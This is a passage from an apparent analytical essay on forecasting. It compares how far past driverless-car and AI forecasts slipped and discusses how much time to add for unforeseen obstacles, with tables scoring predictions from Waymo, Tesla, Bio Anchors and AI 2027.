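| Lyft, September 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | People still drive for most rides | Over 2.0 |
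| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened a small service in San Francisco in February 2022, and GM stopped funding it in December 2024 | 2.0 for the small service |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 new cars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | At least 3,600 cars in September 2026 | Over 1.8 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025, with an employee in each car | Over 4 |

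Brin's ratio is close to the average of 1.5 for the weapon systems that Marshall and Meckling studied. Promises about the number of cars or rides were less accurate. A company can open a service in one suburb once its cars are safe there, but running a million robotaxis also requires factories, depots, permits and customers.

People remember these promises partly because they failed. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a record less open to hindsight, because for several years he has shown the same list of 20 predictions that executives made around 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that the dates for 18 had passed and that none of those had come true, even late. His standard is strict, because he doesn't count a taxi as driverless if a remote worker can give it instructions, and every American service uses such workers.

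Brooks made his own forecasts on 1 January 2018, mostly giving dates before which something would not happen. He expected no driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this" and arrived eight years sooner, though with remote help and less choice about where the car stops. A "no earlier than" forecast is also easy to get right, because it is correct whether the event happens a year after the date or never. Brooks's good score is therefore weak evidence about how much time a forecaster should add.

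Promises for the following year have been more reliable. Waymo opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as it had said it would, and promised five more cities for 2026. By September it had opened in all five and in four others. It was repeating what it had already done elsewhere, which is much easier to schedule than doing it for the first time.

### Where the services stand in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead of its American rivals. It operates in 14 cities, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). The fleet sizes reproduced in Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) add up to at least 3,600 cars, more than half of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Some of the newer cities have only a few dozen cars, and new services aren't always open to everyone at first. Waymo opened its services in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa to anyone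 with the app on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a driver. The total was 271.3 million by June 2026, according to Waymo's safety page. *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* (Fraga, 2026) reports that it passed 300 million by late October.

Waymo's paid rides grew just as fast at first, from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated that trend to a million a week by early 2026, which proved too early. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) gave the end of 2026 instead. The company may miss that date too. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state regulator figures to estimate that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, up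 50% in a year. If its cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total was only about 600,000.

Waymo still loses money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports Waymo's results together with those of some smaller ventures. That division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*).

Amazon's Zoox runs small services in Las Vegas and San Francisco. According to Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Tesla's robotaxis still had an employee in the car or in a car following it in mid-2026. In China, Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about as many as Waymo provided six months earlier.

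### Why handling most of the driving was not enough

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, calls the problem a "march of nines". Working 90% of the time is one nine of reliability, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine means removing nine-tenths of the remaining failures. In Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, Karpathy says that each nine takes about the same amount of work, and that his team got through two or three in his five years.

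If he is right, the time needed depends on the logarithm of the improvement. Suppose a prototype fails once every 100 miles. In Waymo's cities, an ordinary car is in a crash that seriously injures or kills someone about once every 4.8 million miles. Matching that would require a failure rate 48,000 times lower. Since log₁₀(48,000) is about 4.7, the prototype needs 4.7 more nines, which would take 8 to 12 years at Karpathy's pace. Google's cars had completed a set of difficult 100-mile routes by 2010, and the Phoenix service opened ten years later. The close match is partly luck, because most failures on a test drive would not have injured anyone and Karpathy's count is only a rough recollection. But the calculation explains why someone who rode in a good prototype in 2012 could think the work was nearly finished.

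The later nines of reliability are hard to reach partly because engineers rarely see the failures they need to fix. A test fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week encounters a once-in-10,000-mile problem ten times a week, but a once-in-10-million-mile problem only about once every two years. Simulation helps, and so does a larger fleet. Waymo's cars now drive about 2.6 million miles a week in California, so they would encounter the rarer problem about once a month. A company that can open even a limited service therefore finds the next problems sooner.

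Many of the rare situations are easy for a person to handle. In November 2025 a delivery truck was parked outside Brooks's house with a long load sticking out from its side. A Waymo tried three times to get past, and Brooks had to walk toward it to make it back up. A human driver would have seen what was happening and turned around.

In some of these situations, Waymo's cars can request advice from a remote worker. Karpathy suspects that such services have only moved the driver out of sight, and Brooks repeats a belief that the cars need help every few miles. The Californian data suggest that they need it much less often. Hubbard counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter, or one every 206 miles, although the count may leave out requests that the cars send while moving. If each stop took a worker two minutes, the stops would take about 60 hours of work a day, whereas the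 cars, at an average of 15 miles an hour, drive for about 24,000 hours a day. The company has removed nearly all of the driving labour, though it also pays people to clean and charge the cars and to close doors that passengers leave open.

Remote help works badly when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, a precaution Waymo introduced when its fleet was small. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer. Cars waited in the road and blocked junctions until the company paused its service.

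Other work has to be repeated in each place. Before offering rides in an area, Waymo maps it in detail and has staff drive the cars there. Regulators can also delay or stop a service. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging.

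The developers had named many of these obstacles in advance. In 2014 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, acknowledged that his team had not tested the cars in snow and considered heavy rain too dangerous. The need for detailed maps was also publicly known by then. Brin made his 2012 forecast at the signing of a California law that required the state to write rules for driverless cars. Nissan announced in January 2017 that its cars would call on remote human helpers. In 2016 Urmson gave a sensible range, saying the technology might be three years away in some places and thirty in others.

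The main mistake was therefore to underestimate listed obstacles, as the National Ignition Facility's managers did. But "rare situations", like "all other problems" in the car-failure experiment, was a known category whose contents nobody could list. The public forecasts included neither the flood of requests during a power cut nor a car dragging someone during a safety manoeuvre. Engineers who had imagined either one could easily have prepared for it.

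### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

Even a perfect car would need a long record to prove that it was safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how long that record would have to be. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so the failure rate F is 0.0000000109 per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a death is R = 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ.

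Suppose a new car is exactly as dangerous as a human driver. It might still have a clean record for a while by luck. To be 95% confident that it is safer, we need enough miles that such luck would happen only 5% of the time:

Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

The numerator is −2.996. Because F is tiny, ln(R) is almost exactly −F, or −0.0000000109. Dividing gives about 275 million miles. For any rare failure, the answer is about 3 / F.

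A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, less than 0.5% of that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

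Waymo has now passed 275 million miles, but the calculation requires that distance to be driven without a death. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed one person. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a driver was blameless. Waymo itself considers its mileage too low to draw conclusions about deaths.

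Less severe injuries are more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes, including fatal ones, per million miles, so 3 / F is only about 14 million miles. Waymo had had 3 such crashes by June 2026, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. The company chose the comparison and left out freeways, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

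Driverless Future argued in 2016, soon after the calculation appeared, that it contained "major oversights and mistakes". In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher writing on a mailing list objects more specifically that it ignores everything engineers know about a car before it starts driving. For example, suppose tests and simulations have made engineers 90% sure that a car causes a tenth as many deaths as human drivers do, and the only alternative is that it causes just as many. They would then need about 76 million miles without a death to become 95% sure, instead of 275 million. But if the 90% was too high, 76 million miles would be too few.

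Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need evidence besides test drives, and regulators did accept such evidence. A forecaster in 2016 who assumed a hundred-car fleet had to drive the 275 million miles first would have added at least 12 years and ruled out a public service before 2028. The arithmetic was correct, but Waymo did not need to drive those miles before opening its service, and it has collected most of its miles since then.

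### Which AI endpoints need this much reliability

The history of driverless cars can support adding either a lot of time or a little to AI forecasts to allow for unknown obstacles. Karpathy uses it to argue for later dates. He is unimpressed by demonstrations because the failures that remain after a good one are the hardest to fix. In 2025, he estimated that AI agents able to work like an employee were about ten years away, though he admitted that the number came from intuition.

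But forecasters who expected the delays to continue were also wrong. In January 2024, after Cruise lost its permits, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" and warned of another AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapse. Waymo was still operating, and fifteen months later it was giving 250,000 rides a week. The obstacles added about three years to Brin's five-year forecast. Karpathy prefers a much harder endpoint, in which people no longer need a driving licence, and the delay in reaching it is still growing.

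How much of this delay applies to AI depends on whether anyone can catch a mistake before it does harm. A car has a fraction of a second to avoid a collision and can't try again, whereas a coding agent can run tests, discard a bad change and start over. If an AI gets each step of a 1,000-step project right 99.9% of the time, it will finish without an error only 37% of the time. A check that catches and corrects nine in ten errors raises that to 90%, the same as if the AI got each step right 99.99% of the time.

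An Automated Coder or a SAR can therefore tolerate many errors. If 99 of a SAR's 100 ideas fail, the company may still make rapid progress if it can recognise the good one, although failed experiments use up computing power. A SAR would need more reliability or better checks for research mistakes that are harder to catch, such as a subtle flaw in a training run that nobody notices for months.

Patel makes a point similar to Karpathy's when he suggests that a human driver makes a mistake about every seven years, and that companies would struggle to release coding agents held to that standard. But he adds that a coding error can also be catastrophic if it breaks an important system, and that an agent writes code so fast that it would produce seven years' worth much sooner. Karpathy thinks software engineering is in some ways the harder problem, because driving is only one of thousands of things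 that people do. Patel also argues that developers of driverless cars spent years teaching them to recognise basic objects and situations, which today's models can already do. Karpathy agrees only in part, because language models still make many errors. He does accept Patel's argument that software spreads faster because a company can copy a model without building another car.

LEAP's definition of AGI would allow a system to fail completely at a tenth of a job's non-physical tasks. Endpoints that involve medicine, power grids or other dangerous work are more like driving. If professionals make a disastrous error once in 100,000 decisions, an AI would have to make about 300,000 decisions without one to show that it does better. Software could make that many in a day, but finding out whether each was right would take longer, and for a medical diagnosis it might take years.

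The full automation of remote work is stricter in a different way, because it requires AI to do all of the work. Waymo's cars stop for remote help about four times in every 100 rides, so by Brooks's standard they are not driverless, even though people do hardly any of the driving. Similarly, an AI that did 96% of remote work and asked people about the rest could change the economy enormously without meeting the definition. A forecaster who uses this endpoint should decide in advance whether to allow occasional human help, because automating the last few percent could take as long as all the earlier progress.

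## How past AI forecasts fared

Researchers have forecast human-level AI since the 1950s, and the best-known early dates passed long ago without it. By contrast, most forecasts of AI test scores for 2025 and 2026 underestimated how quickly scores would rise.

### The early forecasts

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as language and abstraction. In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, and a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the Robbins conjecture counts as important, both predictions took about four times as long as forecast to come true.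 In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. More than three times that long has now passed, and the prediction has not come true.

Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI. Life magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

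The optimists had working programs that proved theorems in logic and played decent draughts. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused them of a "first-step fallacy", the assumption that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal. The programs handled small, tidy problems, but the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially with the size of the problem, and everyday situations required common knowledge that nobody had written down. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) analyses both the Dartmouth plan and Dreyfus's criticism as case studies.

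Dreyfus was right about the programs of his day, but he belittled their chess and in 1967 lost a game to one of them. A first success doesn't show how far away the goal is.

Famous quotations are a poor sample, so *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database of 95 predicted dates. The experts contradicted one another, and the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Grace traced that last finding, which people still quote, to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

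A more basic problem is that the database contains only predictions somebody chose to publish. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* argues that people publish early dates more readily than late ones, and that optimists are more likely to enter the field, which may bias predictions by decades. A survey from the early 1970s supports this. Most of the computer scientists Donald Michie polled did not expect human-level AI by 2014, but the database counts his whole survey as a single prediction. The field as a whole was therefore probably less overconfident than its most famous members.

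### What researchers said when asked about specific tasks

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives dates such as 2024 for translation, 2027 for driving a truck and 2053 for surgery. Alexander scored the milestones in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found six predictions too early and six too late, which is what unbiased forecasts would produce.

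His best example is writing a high-school history essay, for which the median forecast was 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. But Grace and colleagues' paper gives 2026 for the same milestone. The question's wording may explain the difference. For example, respondents gave 2020 as the year AI would have a 50% chance of recognising new kinds of objects, but they also said 50% when asked for the chance by 2026.

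Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the new respondents expected and none arrived later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had already happened. For example, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more within about three months, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years.

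Alexander suspects that people answer with a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, whatever the current date. In both surveys, respondents put easy-sounding tasks about three years away and hard-sounding ones about fifty. He compares this with Platt's law, the joke that transformative AI is always 30 years away. If the waits had stayed fixed, the predicted dates would have been six years later in the second survey, but the median milestone was only three years later.

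The surveys' dates for human-level AI deserve even less trust, because they shift by decades with the wording of the question, which has no bearing on the obstacles to AI. In 2016, two wordings of nearly the same question produced dates 77 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the corresponding dates were 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey, a gap of 104 years, and that the gap was still 69 years in 2023.

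### Forecasts that were too late

Superforecasters, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, did worse than AI experts on one question about AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* from *If Anyone Builds It*. The AI experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system reached the gold standard with 35 points out of 42. One such miss is only weak evidence about a group's forecasting skill.

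Forecasts about famous open problems missed by much more. In the 2024 survey described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, as Todd reports. The Millennium problems are seven questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Respondents expected to wait almost 30 years, but the wait was under two, a slippage ratio of about 0.06.

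AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. According to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each announced later that month that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) set an easier condition, counting AI that "substantially" assists in solving a Millennium problem. The median expert put the probability at 10% for 2027 and 60% by 2040. Todd's estimate for the end of 2027 was 7%. He expected a large gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea, so his estimate in effect allowed for an obstacle that turned out to be small.

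Todd scored many other forecasts in October 2026, including those he made for LEAP in August 2025. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are tests of difficult mathematics and competitive programming.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
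| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd says he erred because he assumed a pace about halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and because he read low scores as slow progress. A score that doubles every six months takes a year to rise from 2% to 8%, which looks unimpressive, but it reaches 64% eighteen months later.

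*How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* covers a survey of 421 forecasters and reports that OpenAI's o3 model passed their median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 a year early, while the survey was still open.

### Company leaders and sceptics

Todd scored AI company leaders' forecasts as slightly too optimistic. He suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months", a slippage ratio between 1 and 3. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports worse results. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four misses include predictions that AI would write 90% of code and that AI agents would join the workforce, both by the end of 2025.

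The two results are compatible. The ledger counts a forecast as wrong whether the event comes six months late or never happens. It also collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably not the most careful. Todd's measure is more useful for deciding how large an allowance to make because it shows how late the forecasts were.

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and Hinton has conceded the error, according to Bolt (2026) in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*.

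Prominent sceptics haven't done well either. *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, by danluu, checks the claims of a widely read critic of the industry. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew 22% in 2025. An earlier review by danluu found that futurists were generally wrong too, so neither optimism nor scepticism is a reason to trust a forecaster who lacks a good track record.

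The annual State of AI Report, from the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions for the next twelve months and later grades them. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that two of last year's ten predictions were right, five were partly right and three were wrong. This year's list ends with "AGI 2027" without defining it, and Lee asks how anyone will be able to grade that prediction.

### Why Bio Anchors gave a date in the 2050s

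Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, was the most influential AI forecast of its time. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using comparisons such as the human brain. She then estimated how fast the available computation would grow, counting better algorithms as extra computation. If growth is constant, the wait is

years = log(computation needed / computation available) / log(yearly growth factor)

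Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was in the early 2050s. It is too early to score that date, but people can now check the numbers that produced it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she was right that more computation would keep producing better AI, and close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Even her strangest estimate of the computation needed, based on the brains of every animal that ever lived, had little effect on the forecast, because keeping only her most plausible comparison barely changes the result.

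The error in Cotra's forecast came from underestimating how fast effective computation would grow. Cotra expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. If the gap between available and required computation in 2020 was a trillionfold, closing it would take almost 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 at the actual rate.

About three-quarters of that error, on a logarithmic scale, came from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Cotra assumed about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to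 gain, and image recognition had become an easy one.

Cotra then lowered the rate further, to about 30%. She reasoned that researchers could optimise directly for a simple test but not for transformative AI, which might also require progress on several separate problems. This allowance for obstacles she could not specify moved the estimate in the wrong direction, adding about three and a half years in the trillionfold example.

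Forecasters can overlook accelerators as well as obstacles. The model also left out the effect of AI helping with AI research. When Tom Davidson added it in 2023, the median moved from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model, and it gave 2030.

Some of Cotra's critics saw part of the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and briefly mentioned that the evidence on algorithms was thin. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, objected that the final range was too narrow because Cotra had used single values for growth rates that could vary. The model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as today's median forecasts. Cotra had used a very wide range for the computation needed, where the width mattered less, and almost no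 range for algorithmic progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. That hasn't happened so far, but he was right that 2050 was probably too late.

### AI 2027's mixed results

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario with many numerical predictions, which makes it easier to check than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario by pace. A quantity that took twelve months to change as much as the scenario predicted for six has a pace of 50%. They estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, then revised this to about 75% in July 2026 with more data.

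The slippage ratio is one divided by the pace, so a pace of 65% gives a ratio of about 1.5 and 75% gives about 1.3. In the scenario, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. That transition would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029 at a 65% pace, and between about August 2027 and late 2028 at 75%. Both calculations assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected that, not counting any help from AI, the pace would fall as computing power and staff grew more slowly.

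The average depends on how one groups the predictions. Taking each prediction separately instead of averaging by category gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% from the same 2025 data. It also combines very different results:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
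| OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The last row comes from Todd. Revenue was ahead of an unusually aggressive scenario while progress on the coding test was slow. A forecaster who judged the scenario only by revenue would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who used only the coding test.

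The speed-up that AI gives to AI research has been the hardest to grade. In February 2026 it was behind schedule, mostly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how large it had been when they wrote the scenario. They had also been wrong about the trend. By November, Lifland and colleagues put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, using new estimates from METR.

### Obstacles that fell and obstacles that persisted

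Some abilities that people described as out of reach arrived within months. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles designed to test abstract reasoning and defeat memorised answers. The best-known language models scored about 5% in 2024, and o3 reached 87.5% that December. *FrontierMath*'s problems were its contributors' best guesses at what would stump AI, yet the top score rose from 2% to 25% within months of its release, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts. In May 2025 the New York Times repeated a claim that scientists had no hard evidence that AI could recognise irony, but *If Anyone Builds It* points out that models could often do so by late 2024.

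A model can pass a test without overcoming the obstacle the test was meant to represent. ARC-AGI's designers have since written harder puzzles. Mathematics provides stronger evidence of progress because models went on to solve problems that weren't written as tests. The gap Todd expected between solving problems with known answers and producing new ideas did not hold them back for long.

AI has taken longer than forecast to master some physical skills. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but Alexander found in 2023 that it still could not. An endpoint that covers all labour requires such skills, though a SAR and the full automation of remote work do not.

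The obstacles AI overcame quickly involved work that a computer can often check, such as mathematical answers and programs. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts at such work and reward the correct ones. It is harder to reward good judgment in a job where nobody learns for months whether a decision was right. This difference may explain why AI overcame some obstacles sooner than others, but it was easier to see afterwards. In the 2022 survey, the order in which researchers expected AI to reach the milestones correlated only weakly with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2). The milestone they expected soonest was beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which AI had still not done a year later.

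### From benchmarks to real work

Forecasts of AI's economic effects have been more accurate than forecasts of its test scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. The cautious forecasters who were right about the economy badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics over the same 18 months.

A benchmark gives the AI a clear question and everything it needs to answer it. In most jobs, someone must also work out what the question is, find the relevant information, and get other people to act on the answer. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied how 1,819 academic scientists used ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use, and scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests. Faster reading and writing may not speed up discovery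 much if experiments take as long as before.

AI research is closer to a benchmark than most work is, because much of it consists of writing code, running an experiment and looking at a number. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's August 2026 report that AI was doing 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Because this figure measures the work itself, it is better evidence about a SAR than any test score, though the remaining 74% probably includes the tasks hardest to hand over.

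Revenue is also evidence of real use, since customers keep paying only if the product is worth something to them. AI revenue has beaten most forecasts, but it started from almost nothing. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year, about 0.5% of the $20 trillion that Erdil estimates the world pays for remote work. AI can cost far less than the labour it replaces, so its share of the work could be several times larger than 0.5% and still be small.

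AI reached mathematical results earlier than forecast, which is a reason to move a SAR forecast earlier, particularly one that had added years because AI supposedly lacked original ideas. It is a much weaker reason to move the date for full automation of remote work by the same amount, because hardly any forecasts about whole occupations have reached their target dates, and Hinton's forecast for radiologists was too early.

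## How much time to add for unlisted obstacles

Few forecasters state their allowance for unlisted obstacles, but the forecast behind "AI 2027" gives it as a number of months. Other forecasters have argued about whether to add a fixed time or multiply the whole forecast. Forecasters can also count past surprises and estimate how many more to expect.

### The "unknown unknowns" line in the AI 2027 forecast

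*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing power, the company could run thirty copies of this AI for each of its research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks thirty times as fast as the best engineer.

The benchmarks-and-gaps model first estimates when AI will match the best human engineers on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that people work on for up to eight hours. It then adds the time needed to get from there to a superhuman coder, divided into seven gaps. Each gap ends at a milestone strictly harder than the one before, so AI must cross the gaps in order, and the model adds their lengths together. Six of the gaps are specific, and the seventh accounts for "unknown unknowns".

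Forecasters at the company FutureSearch estimated the same gaps. The table shows their median estimate for each gap, with the 80% interval in brackets, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) |
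| Vague goals, with no tests to check the work | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) |
| Sum of the six medians above | 37.0 | 29.6 | 59.9 |
| Unknown unknowns | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) |

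The allowance is about 15% of the sum of the listed medians for Lifland, 10% for Jurkovic and 25% for FutureSearch. These percentages are only a rough guide, because adding medians usually doesn't give the median of the total. Suppose each of three independent gaps has a 60% chance of taking 1 month and a 40% chance of taking 11. Each has a median of 1 month, so the medians add up to 3 months. But all three gaps take 1 month only 22% of the time, and the median total is 13 months.

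Lifland and Jurkovic avoided this mistake by running a simulation many times, drawing a length for each gap in each run and adding the lengths up. They gave the draws a correlation of 0.7, since if one gap is hard to cross, the others probably are too. As a result, the allowance for unlisted obstacles tends to be large in the same runs in which the listed gaps are large.

The median also hides how long the delay could be. Lifland's allowance has a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. The median is the square root of 1 × 30, or 5.5 months, but the long right tail makes the mean much higher. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(30) / (2 × 1.28), or about 1.33, so

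mean = 5.5 × e^(1.33² / 2) ≈ 13 months

Means can be added regardless of correlation. If all the listed gaps were also lognormal, Lifland's intervals would give them a combined mean of roughly 120 months, and the allowance would be about 11% of that.

These are months at the 2024 pace, but the model assumes that AI will increasingly speed up its own development. With Lifland's median inputs, the calendar time is roughly half the listed time if computing power and staff keep growing as before, so the 5.5 months become less than three.

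Neither Lifland nor Jurkovic explains the size of the allowance, and the FutureSearch entry repeats its reasoning about vague goals. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch later gave a reason in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. His leading candidate for an unforeseen difficulty was communication between agents. Even on a single project, a team of agents must decide which approach to try first, divide the work and combine the results. The concern is sensible, but once Schwarz had named it, it belonged on the list with its own milestone and estimate, and the allowance should have shrunk by whatever share of the 14.7 months he had meant for it.

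### A second allowance outside the model

All three sources adjusted their dates again for factors outside the model. Jurkovic's median moved from 2027 to 2028, Lifland's from December 2028 to 2030, and FutureSearch's from January 2032 to November 2033. Schwarz describes the FutureSearch shift as about one year, although the dates are 22 months apart.

Schwarz gives three main reasons for the second adjustment: governments might intervene or a war over Taiwan might disrupt the industry, the leading companies might stumble, and those companies might not make a superhuman coder their top priority. Much of this adjustment is therefore for known risks that the model left out. A forecaster who makes two adjustments should write down what each one covers. Otherwise, they might count the same worry about "some research problem nobody has thought of" twice, by lengthening the seventh gap and then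 pushing back the final date.

In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland corrected the model in response to feedback. The corrections delayed its median date by 15 months, to March 2030, and moved the end of its 80% interval to 2095. The largest correction improved how the model handled diminishing returns in software research, and accounted for about eight months of the delay. None of the corrections added a missing capability to the list. The seventh gap was too small to cover an error of this size, but Lifland's second adjustment had already moved his own median to 2030.

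### Whether new gaps keep appearing

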